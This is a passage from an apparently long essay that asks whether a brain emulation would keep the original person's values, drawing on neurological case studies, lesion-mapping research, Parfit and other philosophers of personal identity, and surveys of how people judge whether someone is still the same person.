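Parkinson's patients have already lost many dopamine neurons, and the disease continues to damage other parts of their brains, so they may be more vulnerable to stimulation than healthy people. Their medication also affects their state of mind. In *Low-frequency activity in the subthalamic nucleus informs about the acute neuropsychiatric state*, 14 patients with their stimulators off scored an average of 9 on a scale of mental state before taking their dopamine medication and 44 after it. When doctors halve a patient's dose after surgery, a change in motivation may be due mostly to the lower dose rather than the electrodes.

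The stimulation is also cruder than most copying errors would be. It forces a steady rhythm on neurons that would normally respond to events, whereas a slightly wrong receptor setting would only make those responses a little too strong or too weak, so the worst cases may exaggerate the danger. But a receptor error could affect the whole brain, while an electrode mainly affects one region and the circuits connected to it.

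The Dutch man's doctors could not improve his movement without affecting his mood, because the same current affected both. An emulation's operators could in principle adjust the circuits for movement and mood separately, or restore an earlier version of the emulation. But they would need to know that something was wrong and which of many settings to change.

The good results in the group studies also depend partly on this kind of correction. Clinics turn away patients with dementia or serious untreated mental illness, and they adjust the stimulator when a patient becomes manic or impulsive. By the time researchers survey patients at six months, doctors may already have fixed the worst problems. The emulation most like these patients would be one that its operators had spent months adjusting with help from people who knew the original well. Ruth's emulation on its first day would be more like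 a patient whose stimulator nobody had yet adjusted.

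## What do brain damage and dementia do to values?

Electrical stimulation changes how a brain region works, but injury and disease can destroy the region. Patients who have lost a region therefore resemble an emulation that omits that region or models it badly. Some keep their intelligence and memories but stop living by their values, while others lose their memories and remain recognizably themselves.

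### Knowing what is right without doing it

*Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (Eslinger and Damasio, 1985) describes a patient called EVR. He was a successful accountant with a family when, at 35, surgeons removed a large tumor that was pressing on both frontal lobes. He lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region also damaged in Damasio's gambling-task patients. His IQ stayed well above average, but he went into business with a disreputable partner and lost his savings, could not keep a job, and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because he compared the menu, seating plan and management of each one.

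EVR still seemed to know how people are supposed to behave. In *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge*, Saver and Damasio (1991) asked him to think of ways to solve social problems, predict the results of an action, and reason about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life. He did as well as healthy people or better.

The tests were easier than EVR's life in one important way, because he never had to settle on an option and live with it. In each test, he was given a clearly defined problem and asked what someone could or should do. Damasio's somatic marker theory attributes EVR's trouble in life to missing gut feelings. Even if that explanation is wrong, EVR could state sensible values and not act on them. Ruth's emulation might similarly explain very well why parents should protect their children's money, and then lose Daniel's inheritance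 through many poor decisions. This could happen without the thrill from risk that a faulty dopamine system might cause.

The age at injury seems to matter. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults whose injuries to this area occurred before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole, and unlike EVR they also reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas. The region may help people learn moral rules in childhood and apply them later, although two cases can only suggest this. An emulation of an adult would already have learned the rules, so a fault in this region would be more likely to affect how it applied them than whether it knew them.

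Phineas Gage is a more famous case but a less useful one. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of his head, and his doctor later reported that friends found him "no longer Gage". Malcolm Macmillan showed in *An Odd Kind of Fame* (2000) that very few firsthand descriptions of Gage exist and that later writers embellished them. Gage spent several years driving stagecoaches in Chile, which suggests that he regained much of his self-control. Even so, *The neurobiology of moral sense* treats his story as unequivocal proof that moral judgment depends on particular brain systems.

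### Judging harm to other people

EVR reasoned normally about dilemmas, but the test scored the quality of his arguments, not his choices. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) examined choices. It compared six patients who had ventromedial damage on both sides with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The ventromedial patients were more likely than the others to approve of personally killing someone, for example by pushing him in front of a runaway trolley, when that was the only way to save several lives.

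The groups gave similar answers when the harm was less direct or the killing was plainly selfish, so the patients still cared whether people died. They seem to have given less weight to the horror of doing the killing themselves. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who sweat more when they consider such dilemmas are less likely to approve of the harm, while ventromedial patients approve of it without this reaction. In the trials described earlier, the serotonin drug citalopram made healthy people less likely to approve of the harm.

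These patients also tend to overlook intentions. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they judge an action mainly by how it turned out. They might therefore see little wrong with a man who tried to poison a colleague and failed.

When the same kind of patients played the ultimatum game for money, they rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, even though this left them with nothing. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the damage makes people coolly devoted to the greater good. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that reduced emotion alone does not easily explain both this result and the patients' answers to the moral dilemmas, and that the game involved real gains and losses, whereas the dilemmas asked only what someone ought to do. Nobody knows whether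 a patient who approves of pushing the man would actually push him.

### The tumor that came back

*Right orbitofrontal tumor with pedophilia symptom and constructional apraxia sign* (Burns and Swerdlow, 2003) describes a 40-year-old teacher who began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He reported no earlier attraction to children. A court convicted him and let him enter a treatment program instead of prison, but the program expelled him for propositioning staff and other patients. The day before his sentencing, he went to a hospital with a headache, and doctors found a large tumor in his right orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye.

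After surgeons removed the tumor, he completed a treatment program and returned home. Several months later he developed headaches and began secretly collecting pornography again. A scan showed that the tumor had regrown, and the urges went away after a second operation.

The behavior followed the tumor twice, so coincidence is unlikely. The man knew that what he was doing was wrong and tried to hide it, so his moral knowledge had survived. It is unclear from the case whether the tumor created a new desire or weakened his control over one he had never acted on or admitted to. To repair an emulation with the same problem, engineers would look for a fault in the circuits that make things attractive if the desire was new, or in the circuits that hold impulses back if his control had weakened.

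### When empathy fails before memory

Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia usually begins in middle age and gradually destroys parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. Its early signs include coldness toward other people, tactless or impulsive behavior, apathy and compulsive habits. Memory often remains fairly good at this stage, unlike in Alzheimer's disease, which typically affects memory first. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia often say they no longer recognize the person.

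In *Acquired sociopathy and frontotemporal dementia*, Mendez, Chen and colleagues (2005) found that 16 of 28 patients with frontotemporal dementia had done things such as assault people, make unwanted sexual advances or break traffic laws, compared with only 2 of 28 patients with Alzheimer's. When interviewed, the patients with frontotemporal dementia knew their actions were wrong and claimed to regret them, but did not act on the regret or seem concerned about the consequences.

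Like EVR, these patients could still state the rule. But they had apparently also lost much of their concern for the people they hurt, which makes this more than a failure of self-control. A woman who apologizes for hitting her husband and then calmly asks for lunch still knows what people owe one another, but it is much less clear that she still values her husband's well-being.

Frontotemporal dementia also sometimes changes what patients say they believe. *Neuroanatomy of the self* (Miller, Seeley and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 72 patients and found 7 with dramatic changes in their political or religious beliefs, style of dress or other lasting preferences. One lifelong conservative became an animal rights activist who hated Republicans. In six of the seven, the disease had mainly affected the frontal lobe on the side not dominant for language, usually the right. Seven cases are few, and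 healthy people also change their politics, but the shared location of the damage makes it more likely that the disease caused these changes.

Frontotemporal dementia is evidence that intact memory does not guarantee intact values. Ruth's emulation, for example, could remember all of Daniel's birthdays and be unmoved by the news that he had cancer. The disease is weaker evidence about exactly which circuits values depend on, because it damages large areas and keeps spreading.

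### When memory fails and character remains

People with dense amnesia have almost the opposite problem. Henry Molaison, known as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of events after a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, describes him in *Permanent Present Tense* (2013) as friendly, polite and willing to help. But he had also lost most of his amygdala, a structure involved in fear, which may have made him more placid.

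In 1985, a brain infection destroyed nearly all of the musician Clive Wearing's memories and left him unable to keep new ones for more than moments. In *Forever Today* (2005), his wife Deborah describes how joyfully he greeted her every time she entered the room, even if she had left only minutes earlier. He could recall very little of their life together, yet she mattered to him in a way nobody else did. Attachment to a particular person seems to be the kind of value that is hardest to separate from shared memories.

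Amnesia can also leave patience intact. A man known as K.C. could not recall any event from his life or imagine one in his future. In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (2012), Kwan, Craver and colleagues gave him choices between smaller sums now and larger sums later. He valued the delayed money about as highly as healthy people did, although he could not picture spending it.

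Moral judgment may depend partly on the hippocampus. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave moral dilemmas to patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. These patients approved of harming one person to save several less often than healthy people did, the opposite of the pattern in ventromedial patients. Skin measurements also showed stronger emotional reactions, and the patients said they had followed their instincts. One possible reason is that people with hippocampal damage have trouble imagining scenes, so the immediate death may matter more to them than the lives they would save later.

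Amnesia can therefore change some values, but it usually harms character less than frontotemporal dementia does. This fits the earlier point that Ruth's emulation could lose its memories of some afternoons with Daniel and still love him. However, although amnesic patients cannot recall many events that shaped them, the effects of those events may survive elsewhere in the brain. A scan that also missed those effects would do more damage than amnesia does.

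### Do the injuries that lead to crime have something in common?

People have begun committing crimes after damage to several parts of the brain. In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018) searched published case reports for something these injuries had in common. They found 17 patients whose crimes were clearly linked in time to a brain lesion, or area of damage. Fifteen had not committed crimes before the lesion, and two stopped after treatment. Twelve had committed violent crimes. At least seven of the lesions did not reach the ventromedial and orbitofrontal areas.

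The team used a method called lesion network mapping, which has four steps:

1. Trace each patient's lesion onto a standard picture of the brain.
2. Using scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest, find the regions whose activity normally rises or falls along with activity at the site of the lesion.
3. Lay the resulting maps on top of one another to find regions that most of the lesions are connected to.
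4. Check whether lesions that cause other symptoms have the same connections.

All 17 lesions were connected to the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. This shared network overlapped with regions that healthy people use to make moral decisions, weigh rewards and work out what others are thinking, but not with regions linked to empathy or self-control. Another 23 cases, in which the timing of the lesion and the crime was less certain, showed nearly the same network.

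Darby and colleagues did not scan or test the patients themselves, so they could not confirm that the network was malfunctioning or that the patients' moral judgment had changed. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that doctors tend to publish a case only when they think a lesion explains the behavior. Most people with such injuries do not become criminals. By the estimates Darby's team cites, violence or crime occurs in about 9% of people with traumatic brain injury and 14% of those with frontal lobe injury. The estimate for behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia is higher, at 37% to 57%, but it includes offenses such as shoplifting and traffic violations.

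Later work suggests that more than one kind of change can make a person aggressive. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns*, mapped 61 lesions in people who had become aggressive and sorted them into two groups. The 47 lesions in the larger group were connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and seemed to involve poor self-restraint. The other 14 were connected to a region important for motivation and resembled lesions that leave people awake but barely moving or speaking. The study is not an independent test of Darby's result, because 29 of its patients had also appeared in his.

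### Lesions and belief

Other teams have used the same method to study religious and political commitments. *A neural network for religious fundamentalism derived from patients with brain lesions* (Ferguson, Asp and colleagues, 2024) covers 106 Vietnam veterans with penetrating head injuries and 84 patients from Iowa, most of whom had had strokes or brain surgery. All of them answered questions such as whether one set of religious teachings contains the truth without error. Higher fundamentalism scores were associated with lesions connected to a network mainly on the right side of the brain.

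The maps from the two groups were very similar (correlation 0.82). But when Ferguson and colleagues used the map from one group to predict individual scores in the other, the correlation was only 0.27 or 0.28, so the map accounted for about 8% of the variation between people (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Upbringing, community and other influences presumably account for much of the rest. Lesion location alone, without the network analysis, did not predict scores. The veterans took the test some 40 years after their injuries and had no earlier score for comparison.

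*A Neural Circuit for Spirituality and Religiosity Derived From Patients With Brain Lesions*, by Ferguson, Schaper and colleagues, had a better design in this respect. It used data from two groups of patients, one of 88 and one of 105. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital, the 88 completed a questionnaire before and after brain tumor surgery, so researchers could look for changes in each person.

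Mass General Brigham's *Brain Circuit Associated with Intensity of Involvement Across the Political Spectrum Identified* describes a 2025 study of 124 male veterans. Those with lesions connected to certain areas involved in cognitive control followed and discussed politics more, while those with lesions connected to the amygdala and part of the temporal lobes did so less. The pattern held for both liberals and conservatives, and the researchers found no relationship between the lesions and the men's political views. An emulation with errors similar to these lesions might keep the original's political views but lose interest in politics or become preoccupied with it.

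### A dispute over the method

In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argued that the method produces much the same map whatever the symptom. They reduced its main steps to one formula:

map = Σ(M × C).

C is a table of connections in healthy brains, with one row for each region, and M records which regions are damaged in each patient. The method adds up the rows of C for every patient's damaged regions. If C covered 1,000 regions and each of 1,000 patients had damage in a different one, the map would be the sum of all the rows, whether the patients were criminals or had migraines. In practice, 20 to 25 scattered lesions are enough to bring the map fairly close to this sum.

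The team reanalyzed 102 published maps, including one for political involvement, and found a significant trace of the sum in 78. They separately tested 78 maps for which they had the original lesions, and 70 did not differ clearly from maps made with random lesions.

Supporters of the method replied that good studies already include a comparison with other symptoms, as in the fourth step above. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that two supporters, Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, reanalyzed their data and concluded that the maps differ between conditions. František Váša, a neuroscientist who does not use the method, thinks the truth is somewhere between the critics' and supporters' views. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, then developed a stricter version, which moves each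 lesion to random places 10,000 times and keeps only the connections that chance does not explain. Some connections remained in the maps for amnesia, stuttering and visual problems, but none remained in the map for migraine. The team did not test maps for crime, religion or politics.

The criticism makes some of the findings about belief hard to interpret. Ferguson's team noticed that their fundamentalism network resembled the one for criminal behavior, but unrelated conditions often produce similar maps. The close match between their two groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both maps came from the same table of healthy connections. The weak prediction of individual scores is better evidence, because no one could tell from the table alone which patients would score higher. It supports a small effect of brain damage on religious attitudes, but an emulation team could not rely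 on it to decide which connections to scan most carefully. The case of the returning tumor does not depend on lesion network mapping.

### Losing a lot of tissue

Some people lose far more of the brain than EVR did and change less. In hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect most of one half of the brain to stop severe epilepsy. In *Why would you remove half a brain?* (1997), Vining, Freeman and colleagues followed 58 children and were struck by how well the children kept their memories, personality and sense of humor, whichever half they had lost.

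Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier (2007) describe a 44-year-old French man in *Brain of a white-collar worker*. Fluid had filled so much of his skull that his brain formed a thin layer around the fluid. His IQ was 75, but he was married with two children and worked as a civil servant.

Neither example shows that an emulation team could leave out half of Ruth's brain. The children's brains were young and had often been diseased for years, so the healthy half may already have taken over some of the other half's functions. The Frenchman's condition dated from infancy, and the fluid may have squeezed much of his brain tissue rather than destroyed it. Doctors' impressions of personality also don't measure values. Still, these cases make it unlikely that values depend on the sheer amount of tissue. A small injury in the wrong place, like EVR's, can harm a person's conduct more than losing half the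 cortex.

### A cortex without its motivating systems

One objection in debates about emulation is that engineers may get the cortex working first, because it is relatively uniform and they can test a model of it by giving it problems to solve. The structures underneath it are more varied, and it is harder to test whether a model gets angry or feels sympathy at the right moments. A working cortex with crude substitutes for those structures might be clever, fluent and well informed about human values without caring about anyone. This is a serious possibility if Byrnes is right that scientists have characterized few of the neurons behind human drives.

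Damage to the basal ganglia can severely reduce a person's motivation while leaving much of their intelligence intact. Some patients become so apathetic that they sit for hours doing nothing and, by their own account, thinking about little. They can still hold a conversation or carry out a task if somebody prompts them.

Schmidt, Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) studied 13 such patients in *Disconnecting force from money*. When told how hard to squeeze a handgrip, the patients did as well as people with Parkinson's disease. Unlike the Parkinson's patients, they did not squeeze harder for larger sums when a harder squeeze would win them more money. Their skin still reacted to the amount at stake, so they seem to have registered what the money was worth without being moved to act on it.

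Treatment can sometimes restore the connection between values and action. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a man who became deeply apathetic after strokes on both sides of the basal ganglia. On a dopamine agonist, he responded to rewards again, became more motivated and saw more of other people. His recovery suggests that he had kept his interests and attachments but lost the ability to act on them. An apathetic emulation of Ruth might likewise keep all her devotion to Daniel but never phone him.

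Not every deep structure is so important. A woman known as S.M. lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare disease. For *The human amygdala and the induction and experience of fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues took her to a haunted house and a shop full of snakes, and neither frightened her. But she still felt other emotions and had raised children. An emulation without fear would probably take more risks than Ruth, but it could still love her son.

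Merker (2007) reports in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* that many children born with almost no cortex smile, laugh, cry and respond differently to familiar people and strangers. Deeper brain systems evidently produce at least the outward signs of emotion and attachment without much help from the cortex, so a model of the cortex alone would probably lack something that contributes to caring.

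None of these patients matches the case that worries the critics. A person who lost all the deeper systems would fall into a coma, because the cortex needs signals from the brainstem to stay awake. The patients had also grown up with working drives, which had decades to shape the cortex before the damage. A cortex copied from Ruth would carry the same kind of history, but a system trained from scratch to behave like a cortex would not. Damage to the basal ganglia also breaks circuits that include the cortex, so researchers cannot use it to tell which part of a value each structure holds.

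Apathy may also make the danger look smaller than it is. A patient who wants nothing does little and harms nobody, but a company that had paid for a working cortex would not leave it idle. It would probably add an artificial reward for finishing tasks. The resulting system might behave like the patients who acted only when somebody prompted them, with the skill to pursue whatever goal its operators gave it but few motives of its own to weigh against that goal.

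A whole-brain scan of Ruth would include the deeper structures, so the objection to a full emulation is that some parts might be emulated less accurately than others. Engineers would probably notice a flaw that made her emulation worse at arithmetic, but one that made it slower to feel sorry for someone could go unnoticed through many rounds of testing, especially if they had built the tests around useful work.

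## If the values changed, would it be the same person?

Suppose the scan preserves all of Ruth's memories, but a fault in the model leaves the emulation bold, sharp-tongued and less interested in her son, Daniel. It answers to her name and can describe his birth in detail. Whether it is Ruth depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

"The same" can mean qualitatively identical (exactly alike) or numerically identical (one and the same thing). *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) illustrates the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls can be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball. When people say that a man is not the same person since his accident, they usually mean that he has changed, not that he has died and someone else has taken his place. An exact emulation would be qualitatively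 identical to Ruth's mind, but it might not be numerically identical to Ruth.

### Parfit's teleporter

Parfit imagines a machine that scans a traveler on Earth, destroys his body and sends the data to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button to start the scan and has the cut from that morning's shave. Some readers think the traveler has gone to Mars, while others think he has died and someone just like him has arrived. A destructive brain scan raises the same question of whether the person survives, with a computer in place of the new body.

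In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a newer scanner leaves the traveler alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks to his replica by video, and the replica promises to look after his family and finish his book. They are clearly two people, since neither feels it when the other pinches himself. Most people would find the traveler's prospects nearly as bad as ordinary death, but Parfit argues that they are about as good as ordinary survival.

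His reason is that ordinary survival consists of links the replica also has. A person at one time is psychologically connected to a person at another if there are direct links between them, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or trait. Connectedness is strong if the number of direct links over any day is at least half the number in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. If Ruth lost 3% of her links each year, only about 30% would remain after 40 years (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30), but the chain of strong connectedness would be unbroken.

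Parfit calls the combination of connectedness and continuity Relation R. According to Steuwer's *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (2020), Parfit thinks this relation is what matters, whatever causes it, so a scanner and a computer could preserve it as well as a living brain does.

Parfit argues that identity itself is not what matters, using cases in which one person divides into two. Applied to emulation, the argument runs like this:

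1. If operators started one accurate emulation from Ruth's scan, its relation to her would contain everything that matters in survival.
2. Starting a second emulation would take nothing away from the first one's relation to her.
3. The two emulations would be different people, so they could not both be Ruth, and neither would have a better claim than the other.
4. Therefore, what matters in survival can be present without identity.

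Someone who thinks the scan kills Ruth will reject the first step. The philosopher David Lewis objected to the third. In his view, two people shared Ruth's life before the scan, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork, so both survive. In a 1976 reply to Lewis, Parfit maintained that identity cannot be what matters. Lewis's solution also has the odd consequence that nobody could say how many people were in a room without knowing whether someone would copy one of them later.

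Parfit thinks some questions about identity are empty. In *A Response* (1987), he compares them to asking whether a club that stops meeting and restarts years later with the same name and rules is the same club. Anyone who knows these facts has nothing more to discover. If people are like clubs in this respect, a team that knew exactly what the scan had kept and lost would already know everything about whether Ruth had survived.

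### Perfect memories, different values

By Parfit's definition, the bold emulation would probably be continuous with Ruth. She had many more memories, skills and factual beliefs than values, so nearly all the links would hold. Even if the fault broke 10% of them, the emulation would have more links to Ruth at eighty than Ruth at eighty had to Ruth at forty.

But counting links seems to miss something, because the missing tenth might include her love for Daniel, and some links may matter more than others. Parfit illustrates this with a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her never to consent, and to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his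 ideals.

The middle-aged landowner would remember being that young man, but the young man would not have survived in the way he had hoped. If Ruth saw her love for Daniel in the same way, an emulation with perfect memories but no love for him would lack what she most wanted to survive. Someone who mainly wanted to go on having experiences might be satisfied with such an emulation.

### An organism, a story or a gradual replacement

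In *The Human Animal* (1997), the philosopher Eric Olson defends animalism, the view that each of us is a human organism. On this view, Ruth was once a fetus with no memories, and she would have gone on existing in a permanent coma. Olson points out that the animal sitting in Ruth's chair has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If Ruth were something other than that animal, the chair would hold two thinkers with the same thoughts, and she could not tell which one she was. It is simpler to suppose she is the animal.

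An emulation is not an organism, so on this view it could not be Ruth even if it had all her values. Critics reply that if surgeons moved Ruth's cerebrum into another body, most people would think she had gone with it. Olson answers that this reaction may reflect what people care about rather than whether the person is still Ruth. He can therefore agree with Parfit that an emulation might preserve much of what matters to Ruth.

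Marya Schechtman, in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), asks instead which actions, experiences and traits are truly a person's own. She answers that they are the ones that belong to the life story the person tells, at least implicitly. The person must be able to explain parts of the story when asked, and the story must fit the facts.

The bold emulation might struggle to meet these conditions. If it said that a technician had mislabeled a receptor, it would explain the change, but not as a development in Ruth's life. If it said it had grown tired of being careful, the story would make sense but be false. An emulation that had changed its mind after years of new experiences could give a better account. Even an accurate emulation would have a problem, because "I raised Daniel" is true only if the emulation is Ruth, which is the point in dispute.

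In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers gives one argument against an emulation being the same person as the original and one for it. In the pessimistic argument, a scan that leaves the original alive produces an emulation that is clearly someone else. Destroying the original's brain would not change the emulation, so it would still be someone else. The optimistic argument imagines replacing 1% of a brain with silicon each month. No single month seems to end anyone's life, so the person should still be there after 100 months. Faster replacement should not change this, even if it took only a moment, which would be much like a destructive scan.

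The two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about whether a person would survive destructive scanning, so at least one must be wrong. Chalmers finds both somewhat persuasive, but he is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, and he would choose that method for himself. Both arguments assume accurate copying. If each month's replacement also changed Ruth's values slightly, the same reasoning would suggest that she could survive even after losing all her original values.

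### Which question matters to whom

A person's values can change over time, as those of Parfit's Russian do, and different people can share the same values, as two accurate emulations of Ruth would. So whether an emulation is Ruth is a separate question from whether it has her values.

An emulation's safety depends mainly on its values. A bank that had trusted Ruth's emulation with money would have reason to worry if the emulation became reckless, even if it were numerically the same person as Ruth. If it kept her values, it would be as trustworthy as she was, even if Olson is right that it is someone new. Its beliefs about who it is could still affect its loyalty to a living original.

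Identity also affects who is accountable. Parfit imagines a court sentencing his replica, Backup, to life in prison for a crime Parfit committed before the scan. Backup protests that he did not exist at the time. Most people would side with him, although Parfit thinks they would do so because of a mistaken belief about identity. If courts agreed with Backup, they could not hold an emulation to its original's promises or debts, and anyone who relied on those promises would need a new agreement with the emulation.

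What matters to someone deciding whether to be scanned depends on why she wants to survive. Parfit distinguishes direct concern about one's future, such as dread of pain and death, from derivative concern, such as wanting to stay alive to protect the people one loves. If Ruth wants someone to go on looking after Daniel, she should care mostly about whether the emulation keeps her values. If she wants to see another spring herself, she needs to know whether the emulation would be her. She might even accept a change in her values, since she could prefer surviving as a reckless person to not surviving.

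*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. The survey asked whether an emulation done as well as possible would be revival with continuity of experience. Of the 46 people invited, 22 replied. Sixteen (73%) thought it would, including 13 who mostly or fully expected it and three who leaned that way. Five (23%) at least leaned against it, and one was unsure.

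Philosophers are more divided. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40.1% thought the teleporter would kill its user and 35.2% thought the user would survive. The survey of 22 people was small, and people who are hopeful about emulation may be more likely to work in biostasis. It also did not ask about an emulation with changed values. As one respondent noted, a faithful emulation would share the original's opinion, so asking it would not settle the question, just as it would not for consciousness.

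### How people judge whether someone is the same

Ordinary people seem to give moral character more weight than a simple count of Parfit's links would. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online experiments. In the first, 148 Americans read one of five versions of a story about Jim, who had a partial brain transplant after a car accident. They rated how far they disagreed that the recipient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement):

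| What Jim lost | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognize objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his life | 3.7 |
| Desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

In the second experiment, 209 people rated from 0% to 100% how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait. Moral traits averaged 61%, other personality traits 52%, desires 40% and memories 39%. Among memories, losing cherished ones of time with parents scored 53%, compared with 22% for memories of commuting. Losing the ability to recognize loved ones scored 69%, higher than most moral traits, so personal attachments seem to matter too.

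In another experiment, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They chose honesty in 89% of the pairs that included it, loyalty in 80% and caution in only 28%. Ruth's friends might therefore accept an emulation that had lost her caution more readily than one that had lost her honesty, although a reckless emulation could do as much damage as a dishonest one. Feldman and Wong successfully replicated the research in 2025, according to *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's online catalog of replications.

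Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then studied real patients. They recruited 248 people through online support groups, mostly spouses, who knew someone with a degenerative disease. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's; 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages concern for others before memory; and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control of movement. The respondents rated how much the patient was still the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The averages were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally.

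In a statistical model of seven possible influences on the sense that a patient had become someone else, moral change was by far the strongest predictor. Its standardized coefficient was 0.73, meaning that respondents who reported one standard deviation more moral change reported about 0.73 standard deviations more change in identity, if the other factors were equal. Language problems had a coefficient of 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in nonmoral personality traits had no measurable effect.

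The same people rated both morality and identity, which may have exaggerated the link. A wife who feels her husband has become a stranger may also rate him as less loyal. The model also measured morality with 15 traits but memory with only one question, so it may have missed a real effect of memory. When the researchers analyzed the Alzheimer's patients separately, using five memory questions, the coefficient for memory was 0.28, compared with 0.52 for morality. With only 114 patients, the memory result could have been due to chance. Moral change probably matters most, but it is less certain that memory loss hardly matters.

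Relationships may partly explain why morality matters so much to people's judgments of identity. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2015) asked people to imagine changes in themselves. The more they expected a change in their moral beliefs to affect their relationships, the more they thought it would change who they were.

The psychologists Starmans and Bloom argue that people in such studies are judging similarity, not numerical identity. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* points out that no bank would stop Phineas Gage from withdrawing his money on the grounds that he was no longer Phineas. De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, reply that similarity alone cannot explain the judgments. One reason to agree is that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. *One—But Not the Same* notes that Tobia found in 2015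 that people were more inclined to say someone remained the same person after becoming morally better than after becoming worse.

### The bias toward a good "true self"

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, replicated earlier experiments on this bias with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed and rated, on a nine-point scale, how well each person's new behavior reflected the deepest part of who they were. Morally good changes averaged 6.81, neutral changes 5.74 and bad changes 5.23. About 65% of those who read about someone overcoming alcoholism attributed the change to the person's true self, compared with 35% when the change went the other way.

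The answers also depended on participants' politics. Liberals gave changes toward liberal values an average of 6.11 and changes toward conservative values 4.89. Conservatives gave them 5.57 and 6.63, respectively.

This bias makes such judgments a poor test of whether an emulation has kept its original's values. Suppose one fault made Ruth's emulation more generous than she had ever been, and another made a second emulation of her meaner by the same amount. Both would be equally inaccurate, but Daniel might say the first had brought out the real Ruth and the second was an impostor. He and a cousin with opposite politics might also disagree about whether an emulation that had become religious was still Ruth.

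### Patients who prefer themselves with stimulation on

Some patients feel that deep brain stimulation has made them more themselves, as Mr. B. seemed to when he called himself "Mr. B. II", while others feel that their new behavior is artificial. Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025), in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, describe a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome who preferred her more "normal" self after the operation, while her family worried that her political and religious views had changed. They report that patients often feel liberated from an illness while relatives mourn the traits they knew.

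One view of authenticity is that everyone has a true self that illness can hide and treatment can reveal. If so, the woman might be right that stimulation uncovered who she really was. But if people tend to see improvements as the true self, her feeling of authenticity may just show that she likes the change. Another view is that people partly create themselves, and that a change is authentic if they can make it part of their life story. This allows for real growth, but a person can also build a story around a change caused by a faulty device.

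Glannon asks whether the Dutch man who chose mania could govern his own decisions, whereas the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer thinks his choice had more to do with feeling authentic. Richter adds that someone whose personality has changed greatly can still act intentionally, which makes authenticity hard to judge from behavior. Inner conflict doesn't settle whether someone is authentic either, since a person who accepts the arguments against eating meat but eats it anyway may be fully authentic. An emulation that felt torn might therefore be as authentic as one that was content.

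The evidence in this debate is thin. Of the 77 works that Shaw and colleagues reviewed, 65 were commentaries, literature reviews or similar pieces, and only two were original studies with quantitative data.

### Who should approve a change?

Even if nobody can say which self is authentic, an emulation team still has to decide which changes to allow. It could require Ruth's approval beforehand, the emulation's approval afterwards, or both. *Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, helps to show how each standard can fail. It discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that can teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. In a more fanciful example, a person's friends have all become vampires and say they love it, but cannot explain it to a human. Being uploaded could be transformative in the same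 way.

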